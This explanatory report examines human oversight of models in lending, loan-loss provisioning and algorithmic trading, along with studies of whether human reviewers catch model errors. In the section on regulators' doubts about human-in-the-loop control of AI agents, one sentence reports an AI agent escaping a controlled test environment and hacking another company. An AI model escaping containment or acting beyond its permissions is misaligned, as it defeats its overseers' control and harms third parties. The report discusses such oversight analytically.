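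Reviewing the car loan would still save more than it costs even if the reviewer corrected only 8% of the errors. The result depends more on how often the model is wrong. If the chance of error is 0.5% for applicants with long, clean records, the expected saving falls to $22.50, which is less than the $27 in costs. The lender should therefore refer applications that are both large and doubtful, not every large one. To estimate the chance of error for each group, it also has to review a few randomly chosen applications that the rule would not refer.

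The rule works badly for refusals. If the model wrongly refuses a good car buyer, the lender loses only its $600 margin, so the expected saving from a review is $12, which is less than the $15 cost even before counting any bad loans that reviewers let through. A lender that considered only its own money would never review a refusal. But the applicant may lose far more than $600 if she can't get to work without the car. A fair calculation would add her loss to L, and the laws that let applicants ask for a review apply even when the review would cost the lender more than it saves.

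### Errors that thousands of loans share

The rule also assumes that a reviewer can find the mistake by looking at the case. Suppose the lender makes 40,000 tyre loans a year, and a wrong weight in the scorecard means 8% of borrowers will default instead of the predicted 4%. The extra expected loss is only $9 a loan, but $360,000 across all of them.

The referral rule would send none of these loans to an underwriter. Sending them all would cost $600,000, and the underwriters would find almost nothing because each file looks normal and c is close to zero, so lowering the referral threshold wouldn't help.

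An analyst who compares predicted with actual defaults can find the error, and correcting the weight fixes every future loan at once. The calculation for this kind of check therefore includes the number of loans. If there is a 5% chance of such an error in a given year and an 80% chance that the analyst finds it in time to prevent the loss, the expected saving is:

0.05 × $9 × 40,000 × 0.80 = $14,400

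Two weeks of the analyst's time costs $5,250 at the underwriters' rate of $75 an hour. The $14,400 saving is an upper limit, because in practice the analyst would find the error only after some borrowers had defaulted, but even half of it would cover that cost. For 1,000 loans, the check would cost about the same but save only $360.

### Doubts about keeping a human in the loop

In 2026 some senior officials questioned whether keeping a human in the loop is a good control for newer forms of AI. In May, Alexander's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026) reported that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered human review of individual generative AI outputs inadequate and thought it more important for someone to stay accountable for the whole process. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks having a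 person in the loop for every action an AI agent takes is unlikely to be realistic, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

Firms had raised the same problem with the Bank. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that, at meetings in late 2025, several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around whole systems, and doubted that validators could keep relying on understanding a model's inner workings. Their view calls for some caution, because firms would save money on reviewers if supervisors agreed. But the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of an expert group that advises the Bank also expected human-in-the-loop oversight to come under strain as firms adopt agents.

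The number of actions is a strong argument against having a person approve each one. If a bank's agents take 50,000 actions a day and each approval takes five minutes, the bank needs almost 600 approvers. The tasks are also getting longer. In the June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that the length of software task that the latest models could complete was doubling about every four months in 2024, compared with every seven months in 2019. At the faster rate, tasks become eight times as long in a year, so each approval covers many more unseen steps.

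Making an executive accountable for the process gives her a strong reason to find mistakes, but she still needs a way to find them. Sometimes the only practical way is for a person to review the case before the money is paid.

The Financial Stability Board's guidance supports keeping people in the loop where the risk is high. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the Board's June proposals on oversight as shaped by the limits of human review at scale. After the consultation, the Board called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses, alongside the approval triggers for agents. The Express Tribune links policymakers' concern to a series of incidents, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked another AI company.

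These positions are closer than they sound, because the officials object to reviewing every output, while the Board wants people to approve the risky ones. A bank could require approval when its agent pays a new recipient more than $10,000 or changes a customer's bank details. If 0.2% of the 50,000 actions need approval, people would have to approve 100 a day, which takes a little over eight hours. The bank would have to rely on limits and monitoring to control the other 49,900.

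Case-level review is also the only way to use facts that the model never receives, such as the building firm's lost customer. The officials' doubts about volume hardly apply to a lender making a few hundred large loans a year.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the authority to act on her own judgement. If an underwriter has to ask the sales manager before she refuses a loan that the model approved, the sales manager is the real reviewer. The lender should set her limit in writing, for example $25,000 per loan, and name the person who decides on larger loans.

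Training should cover this particular model as well as lending in general. An underwriter should know which facts the scorecard uses, which are not available to it, and where it has been wrong before. The RBI expects overseers to understand how a model works well enough to challenge it, override it or pass a concern upwards.

How long reviewers spend on each file depends partly on the hours available and partly on how managers measure performance. A lender that budgets 12 minutes a file but praises whoever clears the most files encourages reviewers to spend less than 12. In its draft, the RBI asks firms to consider decision fatigue, over-reliance on outputs and automation bias, and to revise their arrangements in light of overrides, incidents and near misses. Breaks and a varied workload may help with fatigue, but experiments on human reviewers give little reason to assume that well-rested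 people catch most model errors.

Independence is the hardest to provide, because underwriters normally belong to the first line. The lender can at least avoid tying their pay to the number of loans they approve and have someone outside the sales team judge their work. It should also keep disagreeing with the model from taking much more effort than agreeing, because tired reviewers will approve loans if approval takes one click and refusal takes a page of explanation.

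### Models whose maker withholds the details

When a lender buys a model, the maker may refuse to reveal the weights, the training data or even the list of inputs. The lender still needs an owner, a validator and an approver who are on its staff or work under its direction. Under the RBI's draft, a firm is accountable for validating a model it buys and for the model's outcomes.

The lender's best chance to get information from a supplier is before it signs the contract. The RBI expects the contract to provide enough technical documentation for validation, audit rights for the firm and its supervisor, and arrangements for continuity and exit. Negotiating these terms can be slow. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables complained that AI suppliers varied in how well they knew the compliance requirements of regulated firms, and several suggested that the Bank bring suppliers and firms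 together to agree minimum standards. Participants also noted that changing supplier may become harder once a model is part of agents that run throughout a firm.

A validator can learn a lot without seeing inside the model. The lender can run the model on 10,000 old applications and compare the scores with whether the borrowers later repaid. The validator can change one input at a time to see whether a small rise in income ever lowers someone's score. The validator can also compare the results with those of a simple scorecard that the lender built itself to find applicants the two models treat differently, and an underwriter can read some of those applicants' files.

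Such tests can't show how the model would behave with applicants unlike those in the old files, and good results may be misleading if the supplier trained the model on the same loans. If a supplier won't disclose enough, the RBI tells firms to identify and reduce the resulting risks, for example by restricting the model's use. The car lender might use the score only for loans below $5,000 and require an underwriter to decide larger loans without relying on it.

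In April 2023 the PRA, a British regulator, fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that the bank supervised its outsourcing properly when it moved customers to a new IT system in 2018. Although the case did not concern a model, an executive who accepts a vendor's assurance about a credit model without having anyone test it could face similar questions.

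## Overriding, adjusting and stopping a model

A reviewer also needs to know what she may change. Staff can override a model by replacing its answer in a single case, such as a refused loan. They can also add an overlay, which adjusts the model's results across a portfolio. Trading algorithms act too fast for either, so staff set limits in advance and keep the power to stop the system. None of these interventions depends on the model's technique, because people can act on its inputs and results without changing its inner workings.

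### Overriding a credit decision

A higher credit score usually means a lower probability of default. A lender picks a cut-off, say 200 points, and normally refuses anyone below it. An underwriter who approves someone below the cut-off makes a low-side override, and one who refuses someone above it makes a high-side override.

The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), which the agency withdrew in April 2026, is still a useful guide to controlling overrides. It sorts them by reason:

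- Policy overrides: management has made a special rule for certain applications.
- Informational overrides: the underwriter knows something the scorecard doesn't use, such as the applicant's large deposits at the bank.
- Intuitive overrides: the underwriter has a gut feeling.

When an underwriter overrides the score, she picks a reason code, and the lender later compares how the loans under each code performed. If loans approved through informational overrides are mostly repaid and those approved through intuitive overrides mostly default, the lender can forbid only intuitive overrides. The OCC wanted banks to phase out any overrides they couldn't show were effective.

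It also wanted each bank to set a maximum rate, and recommended these definitions:

low-side override rate = approvals below the cut-off / applicants below the cut-off

high-side override rate = refusals above the cut-off / applicants above the cut-off

The OCC set no maximum of its own, because a reasonable rate depends on the product and on how much the bank relies on the score. A high rate can mean that underwriters are ignoring a good scorecard, or that the scorecard lacks something important. The reason codes help distinguish the two. If underwriters give deposits at the bank as the reason for half the overrides, the analysts should probably test deposits as a new variable.

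A lender can make its override rate look low by changing what counts as an override. Some banks send everyone who scores between 190 and 210 to an underwriter and leave those decisions out of the override figures. Suppose underwriters approve 6 of the 300 applicants who score below 190 and 120 of the 200 who score within the band. The low-side override rate is 2% if the band is left out. The OCC considered this practice inappropriate and recommended counting from the top of the band, which gives 126 approvals out of 500, or about 25%. The higher figure is more informative because underwriters exercise most of their judgement within the band.

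Overrides also create a legal risk. If the score alone decides, the lender can treat two applicants differently because their scores differ. But underwriters who can make exceptions may make them more readily for some groups. The OCC told its examiners to look for this by, for example, comparing white applicants whom underwriters had approved below the cut-off with Black applicants who had similar scores but were refused.

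Discrimination in lending is still illegal, but banks now have less official advice on monitoring overrides. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, lists override analysis among the topics that the April guidance no longer discusses in detail. A bank that drops its override-tracking report would find it harder to answer a discrimination claim.

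### Four defaults among twenty loans

Suppose 400 applicants score below a lender's cut-off and underwriters approve 20 of them, a low-side override rate of 5%. Two years later, 4 of the 20 have defaulted, a default rate of 20%, compared with 5% for loans above the cut-off.

Even so few cases are good evidence that these loans were riskier than ordinary ones. If their true default rate were also 5%, four or more defaults among 20 would happen only about 1.6% of the time. The loans also lost money. If they were car loans like those in the earlier example, the 16 good ones earned $600 each and the 4 bad ones lost $9,000 each, for a total loss of $26,400.

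The lender still doesn't know the true default rate with any precision. A 95% confidence interval, the range of rates reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 6% to 44%.

The four defaults also do not prove that the underwriters chose badly, because the scorecard had already marked these applicants as risky. The fair comparison is with the number of defaults it predicted for the same 20 people. If it predicted a 30% default rate, the lender should have expected six defaults, so the underwriters may have picked the better risks. They may also have been lucky, since a true rate of 30% would still produce four or fewer defaults 24% of the time. The lender would need roughly 150 such loans to have a good chance of telling a 20% default rate from a 30% one.

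The lender can't use the other 380 applicants to settle the question, because it refused them and never learned whether they would have repaid. High-side overrides have the same problem, since they are all refusals. To get evidence on those overrides, a lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants its underwriters would have refused.

### Overrides in capital models

Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, which the EBA quotes in a published answer to a bank, covers overrides of the models that set a bank's capital. Banks must document when human judgement may override a model's inputs or outputs, and who approves the overrides. They must also record each override and the person responsible, and analyse how the overridden loans perform, including the results for each person responsible for overrides.

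One person's results can easily mislead. Suppose five underwriters made four of the 20 approvals each, and every loan had the same 20% chance of default. There would be a 63% chance that at least one underwriter had two or more defaults through bad luck alone. A manager should read that underwriter's files before drawing any conclusion about her judgement.

The article covers inputs as well as outputs. *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), from Better Regulation's copy of the EBA's guidelines, sets out the distinction. For the building firm that lost its biggest customer, the loan officer could lower the revenue figure and let the model calculate a new grade, which is an input override. Or she could leave the figures alone and move the firm down a grade herself, which is an output override. The input override is easier to check, because a colleague can ask whether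 the new revenue figure is realistic.

Overrides also affect the model's later estimates. Suppose a model puts 200 firms in grade C and 8 of them default, a rate of 4%. Officers have moved another 50 firms down into grade C after bad news, and 5 of those default. The grade's actual default rate is 13 out of 250, or 5.2%. If analysts use only the firms the model put there, they will estimate 4%, and the bank will hold too little capital. The EBA says banks should generally base these estimates on grades after overrides. If the old grades no longer fit a new model, the bank should adjust its estimate as far as possible and add a margin for the uncertainty.

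A bank can also check whether overrides improve the model's ranking of borrowers. For many pairs of firms, one that defaulted and one that didn't, it counts how often the defaulter had the worse grade. If the model ranks 78% of the pairs correctly and the final grades only 74%, the overrides made the ranking worse. According to the Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, a reference page on these rules, banks should regularly compare performance before and after overrides and improve the model if overrides are numerous.

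### Staff discretion at Earnest

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) emphasises the company's AI models, but many of the allegations concern staff decisions and hand-written rules. Earnest denied the allegations, and because the settlement replaced a lawsuit, no court ruled on them.

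According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document, Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to a model's recommendation. In practice, the office alleged, underwriters could override both decisions and prices until 2018. Earnest had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no practice for recording them. Underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no guidance on how to balance them. An underwriter could, for example, offer a discount to an applicant with a job at a top law firm even if the score called for a higher rate. Applicants with similar finances sometimes got different outcomes.

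Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard, with variables and weights that people chose by hand. Until September 2017 it used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college, and the office separately alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white applicants. Until June 2023, a fixed rule also refused applicants who didn't have at least a green card. The office alleged that Earnest never tested its models for such disparities.

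The allegation of a measured racial disparity therefore concerns the scorecard. The office alleged mainly that overrides were inconsistent and uncontrolled, but it also accused Earnest of failing to guard against unequal outcomes in staff decisions.

The office said the two problems were connected because Earnest designed a later model at least partly to replicate earlier decisions that the office considered arbitrary. Training a model on underwriters' past decisions preserves their habits even if they no longer make the decisions themselves.

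Reason codes also failed, because employees who refused an applicant chose from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the real reasons, such as certain facts about the applicant's education. If the true reason was missing, they picked another, and the applicant received a letter with the wrong explanation. A menu should therefore include an "other" option with a text box, and someone should regularly read what staff write in it.

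Under the settlement, Earnest may still use human judgement, but it must train its underwriters in fair-lending law and check their decisions every year. It must also document each decision and keep the record for at least four years.

### Adjusting loan-loss provisions

Banks use overlays mostly in their accounts, where the international standard IFRS 9 requires them to set money aside for expected credit losses before borrowers default. A model estimates the amount from past data, and managers adjust it if they think the model has missed something. This adjustment is the overlay, which accountants also call a "post-model adjustment", and it doesn't change any customer's loan.

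Suppose a bank's model expects 3% of its borrowers to default. The bank has $120 million of loans to restaurants, and energy prices have just doubled. The model doesn't use energy prices, but the bank's credit staff look at the restaurants' accounts and conclude that 8% of them will default. If the bank loses 60% of the balance on each default, the overlay is:

$120 million × (0.08 − 0.03) × 0.60 = $3.6 million

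The pandemic made such adjustments common because it broke the link between the economy and defaults. Analysts had estimated their models from earlier recessions, when defaults rose with unemployment. In 2020 economies shrank suddenly, but governments supported wages and guaranteed loans, and many banks let borrowers postpone payments. A model based on the unemployment rate could predict many defaults that this support would prevent, while one based on missed payments could fail to flag a struggling borrower who had been allowed to stop paying. Managers therefore had reasons to adjust provisions in either direction.

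Other unfamiliar risks followed. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, lists energy supply, geopolitics, inflation, high interest rates and climate change in its review *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024).

Overlays have since become somewhat less important but are still large. Forvis Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks* (2026), an accounting firm's study of major banks' annual reports for 2025, found that overlays made up 9% of loan-loss allowances, down from 10% a year earlier. At a bank with $5 billion of allowances, that would be $450 million.

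Supervisors began to press banks harder on these adjustments in late 2023, when the EBA and the Bank of England raised concerns within a few weeks of each other, according to the trade-press article *European regulators turn up the heat on IFRS 9 model overlays*. The ECB then examined how banks calculate and govern their overlays, according to Banco de España's *Supervision Report 2024*. The ECB sent individual banks numerous findings and its expectations for fixing the weaknesses.

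The accounting firm KPMG (2024) reads the ECB's results as showing that many banks still made insufficient provisions for novel risks, or none at all. In its *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL* (2025), the Prudential Regulation Authority likewise tells British firms to challenge whether their adjustments are complete. An overlay that a bank renews every year for the same reason is a sign that the model needs work, and the regulator also encourages firms to carry through their plans to improve or replace models with longstanding limitations.

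A weakly supported overlay is hard to challenge and hard to remove. If managers had reached the same $3.6 million by adding a round percentage "for uncertainty", nobody could say a year later whether they had been right. With the restaurant calculation, staff can compare the assumed 8% default rate with what happened. If the rate now looks like 4%, the bank needs only $0.72 million and can release the other $2.88 million.

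That release would add $2.88 million to the bank's pre-tax profit, which gives managers a reason to time it for a bad year. The bank can reduce the temptation by writing down in advance the conditions for ending the overlay and having someone whose bonus doesn't depend on profit approve the release. It also has to remove the overlay if analysts add energy prices to the model, or it will count the same losses twice.

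### Setting trading limits in advance

People usually have time to look at a result for a loan or provision before they act on it, but a trading algorithm can do serious damage within seconds. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explains the US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, gives the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Reading those orders at five seconds each would take one person almost a week of continuous work.

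The market access rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before they reach it. The system must reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The rule ended "naked" access, in which customers sent orders under a broker's identity without the broker filtering them. With limited exceptions, the broker must control the checks itself. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply. Mondaq reports that the trading firm Knight Capital paid $12 million in 2013 to settle charges under this rule.

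The EU's equivalent, which people in the industry call RTS 6, is more detailed. Britain kept it after leaving the EU, and the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is the British version. The main controls work at different moments:

| When | What must happen |
|---|---|
| Before the firm starts using the algorithm | The firm sets limits on prices, order numbers and values, positions, and the number of instruments and trading venues |
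| Before each order goes out | The system blocks orders outside a price range or above a maximum size or value, and caps the number of messages |
| After a set number of repeated executions | The system switches itself off until a designated employee switches it on again |
| While the algorithm is trading | The trader and an independent risk team watch in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event |
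| In an emergency | The firm can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders |

Alerts alone aren't enough, as the SEC's example shows. The faulty algorithm could send 5,000 orders worth $30 million in the five seconds before an alert. With a total limit of $10 million, the system would start rejecting orders in less than two seconds, before anyone knew there was a problem. People still make the important judgement, but they make it earlier, when they set the limit.

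Adding a person who approves each order doesn't exempt a firm from these rules. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from ESMA, the EU's markets authority, explains that trading is still algorithmic if a computer chose the order's price, timing or quantity. This applies whether the computer used a simple rule or a machine-learning system.

#### Stopping the algorithm

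The "kill functionality" is a firm's emergency power to cancel orders, but only those that haven't yet been executed. If a faulty algorithm has bought $80 million of shares and has another $20 million of orders waiting, the kill function cancels the waiting orders, but the firm still owns the shares, and selling them all at once could push the price down. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage positions after a shutdown, and to be able to shut down without causing disorder in the market. They must test these plans every year.

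Stopping a model can also create risk. If an algorithm buys shares and then sells futures to protect the firm against a fall in price, stopping it between the two steps leaves the firm unprotected. The person with authority to stop it should know which trades to complete before doing so.

#### Overriding a limit

Sometimes a blocked order is correct. A pension fund may want to sell $60 million of one share when the limit is $50 million. Under RTS 6, a firm may release a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management team has to verify it and a designated person has to authorise it, so the trader who wants the order can't release it alone.

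Many firms also use "soft" blocks, which hold an order for review, alongside "hard" blocks, which reject it. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended. Soft blocks can fail in the same way as credit overrides if staff release every order without much thought. *Market Access Rule*, a list of findings from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, recommends that staff document why they released an order and that a supervisor separately review those reasons.

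FINRA also found firms whose limits were unreasonable for their business. If a firm's largest normal order is $2 million, a $50 million limit will let through an order with an extra zero. Other firms raised limits during the day without approval or a recorded reason, or had no adequate procedure for restoring them. A limit raised from $50 million to $200 million for one customer's trade on Monday may still be $200 million when a different algorithm goes wrong on Thursday. It is safest for the system to restore the old limit automatically, and FINRA recommends that firms test whether it does.

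## Whether human reviewers catch model errors

Letting people override a model helps only if they do it in the right cases. In studies of lending, loan officers improve on a model mainly when they can get information about the borrower that the model lacks. They also reverse correct decisions, which can cancel out the benefit. In experiments across many fields, a person and an AI system working together have on average done worse than the better of the two alone.

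Review makes decisions more accurate when:

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of the model's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of the model's correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. As in the earlier calculation of which loans to refer, the reviewer is an underwriter with c at 50% and f at 2%. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

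| Model's error rate | Errors | Errors corrected | Correct decisions reversed | Net effect on correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 32 more |
| 4% | 40 | 20 | 19 | 1 more |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 15 fewer |

The underwriter is equally skilled in every row, but a better model leaves her fewer mistakes to find and more correct decisions that she could wrongly overturn. Reviewing large loans can still save money at a 1% error rate. But she may also become less attentive when she rarely finds a mistake, which would lower c.

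### Loan officers with the final say

A small-business lender in China provides some of the most detailed recent evidence. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that 24 of the lender's officers approved in 2024. The lender had fully automated its decisions in 2021 but brought people back in mid-2023, partly to reach businesses that are harder to judge from data. A machine-learning model now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

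The lender earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan on the officers' terms, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the model's. The officers' changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. Officers improved profit more when their notes recorded facts the model lacked, such as a son who might help with repayments or a lawsuit that was about to end.

It is hard to tell from these figures whether the officers caught bad loans. Their average loan was 27% larger than the model recommended, and most of the difference in profit came from loan size. Chen and colleagues estimated the profit on the model's terms by assuming that borrowers would have defaulted just as often. So if an officer approved someone the model would have refused, and that borrower defaulted, the estimate includes a loss for the model too. The lender also keeps no data on applicants it refused, so nobody can count the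 bad loans that officers stopped. There were probably few, because officers rarely refuse an applicant whom the model approves.

Another field experiment, *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), looked more directly at corrections by people who evaluated loan applications with an algorithm's recommendation. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which people corrected its mistakes. People who disagreed too often made the results worse. The useful disagreements mostly occurred where the algorithm's output seemed inconsistent, for example when it recommended refusal but highlighted factors that favoured the applicant. The corrections reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals, though Lu gives no figures for either.

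A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence that discretion can help. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a platform that scores business customers for suppliers that sell to them on credit. The platform's neural network recommends a credit line for each customer. The researchers took 428 of these suppliers, with close to 500,000 customers between them, and gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the recommendation.

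Lenders who had the slider departed further from the model's recommendations, and their borrowers' payment behaviour and credit scores improved more than those of the other group's borrowers. The improvement came only from private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. The extra discretion made no measurable difference for other private firms or for public companies. When lenders were competing hard for a customer, those with the slider took on more risk but won larger orders.

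Costello and colleagues think the lenders were using private information. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, points out that the extra changes were concentrated on newer clients, about whom a lender has had little time to learn anything. He suggests other explanations, including salience, meaning that the slider may have drawn lenders' attention to particular accounts. If he is right, a prompt to look again might help even a reviewer who has no private information. (Costello was on the platform's advisory board.)

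Bank records give some reason for caution about overrides. *Gender and Credit Risk*, a study of close to half a million loans, found that, for the same risk score, loans handled by female officers had a delinquency rate about 15% lower than those handled by male officers. The women also followed the recommendations of the bank's expert system more often, which may explain the lower rate, but the two groups could have differed in other ways.

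*Rise of the Machines* describes a randomised experiment in car lending that compared an algorithm's underwriting with people's. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than people's. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones, which lenders often refer to a person. An underwriter who also sees the algorithm's recommendation might do better. Still, a lender shouldn't assume that people will judge a case well just because it is difficult for the model.

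A reviewer can change how customers respond to a model. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, gave customers of a large European savings bank investment advice from AI alone or from AI with a banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice. It made customers more likely to follow the advice, especially on riskier decisions, and they ended up better off as a result. If the advice had been bad, following it more often would presumably have cost them money.

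### Bankers who received discriminatory advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals would resist a model that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). It recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany, and asked them each to make 12 choices between pairs of applicants.

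The bankers chose whom to lend to. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier played a game in which they received a loan, tripled it and decided how much to pay back. Each banker saw the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if the applicant they chose had paid back more. The hiring professionals chose workers for a simple arithmetic task.

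Of the participants, 460 decided alone and 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they were using, and warned the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two AIs to the same small extent. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

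The discriminatory advice still affected their choices. Without AI, participants tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias did not. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. The distinction may matter little to an applicant, because participants ignored much of the good advice and still moved towards bad advice. Changing the model worked better than warning its users, at least for gender. However, leaving out gender and nationality cut the banking model's measured accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%.

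The experiment was simpler than real lending. Participants couldn't phone an applicant or ask for a payslip, and only a few euros were at stake. But follow-up interviews suggest that some of the problem would remain in a real bank. The 13 participants interviewed put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

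In actual mortgage lending, people may add less bias than the experiment suggests. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential data on lenders' decisions and the recommendations of automated systems that did not consider race. Differences in applicants' recorded risk explained most of the racial gap in refusals. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of that. These findings don't show whether lenders would correct a biased model.

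### People and AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with tasks ranging from classifying images to predicting house prices. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an underwriter does.

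On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which researchers usually call small. It was 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, such as approve or refuse.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design:

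| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

People's changes to the AI's answers reduced the number of correct answers by four per 100 hotel reviews, but increased it by 17 per 100 bird pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

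AI has improved greatly since these experiments, so human reviewers would probably lower its accuracy on more tasks now. Loan officers do have an advantage over someone looking at a picture of a bird, because they can ask the borrower questions. Some people are also much better reviewers than others. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who use algorithms, found that judges often override the recommendations and that a minority of judges do better than the algorithm.

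More recent work suggests that the experiments put people at a disadvantage. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. In a typical study, people had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never learned whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. Human-AI combinations did somewhat better with feedback than without, but none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else may explain the difference.

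### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. In his view, people mostly can't provide the oversight these rules require. But the rules make a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to adopt, and when it hurts someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person overseeing it. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

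Green wrote about government, but a lender could make the same mistake. Suppose a validator finds that a new scorecard is unreliable for self-employed applicants, and the lender launches it anyway because an underwriter will review every file. If the underwriter can't tell which scores are wrong, her review protects no one, even though it was the reason for the launch. Banks that validate their models already do part of what Green wants, since they have to justify a model before they use it. They much less often have to show that their reviewers catch the model's errors.

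One reply is that a reviewer may have information the model lacks. The studies by Costello and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues support this for small, private businesses, but neither gives a reason to expect much from a reviewer who sees only the data the model used.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list several roles for a human reviewer besides catching errors, including justifying a decision, protecting people's dignity and being accountable. An applicant may value a chance to explain herself to someone even if the answer doesn't change. Accountability was also one of the reasons financial authorities wanted people involved in AI decisions.

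This is a good reason to have a responsible person, but Green's worry about blame remains. An underwriter with 12 minutes for each file and no say over the scorecard can prevent very little but is easy to blame. It would be fairer to hold responsible the executive who approved the arrangement.

Many of Green's critics and allies agree that the design of the review matters more than the presence of a reviewer. Crootof and colleagues want policymakers to regulate the whole system of people and machine. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, treats oversight as one layer of risk management that can't address every risk, and calls for ways to evaluate whether it works. Walter (2023) is stricter and would use human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

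### What makes reviewers better or worse

Explanations are a popular remedy, but they have not worked well on their own. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after they were told how it worked and had used it for several rounds.

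Explanations may help more if people also find out whether the AI was right. In experiments with explanations, Berger and colleagues found that people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone if people got no feedback, and 0.30 better if they did. The second figure is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

Feedback is hard to give in lending because a borrower may take two years to default, and the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A lender could instead train its underwriters on old loans and tell them the outcome right after each decision.

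Explanations helped more in two lending experiments. Wang and colleagues varied whether evaluators saw the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators who saw them didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often, but their disagreements were more accurate. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang's experiment at a large Asian microloan company, evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a lot of information about the applicant and the machine's explanation. In both experiments, evaluators had an application to check the explanation against.

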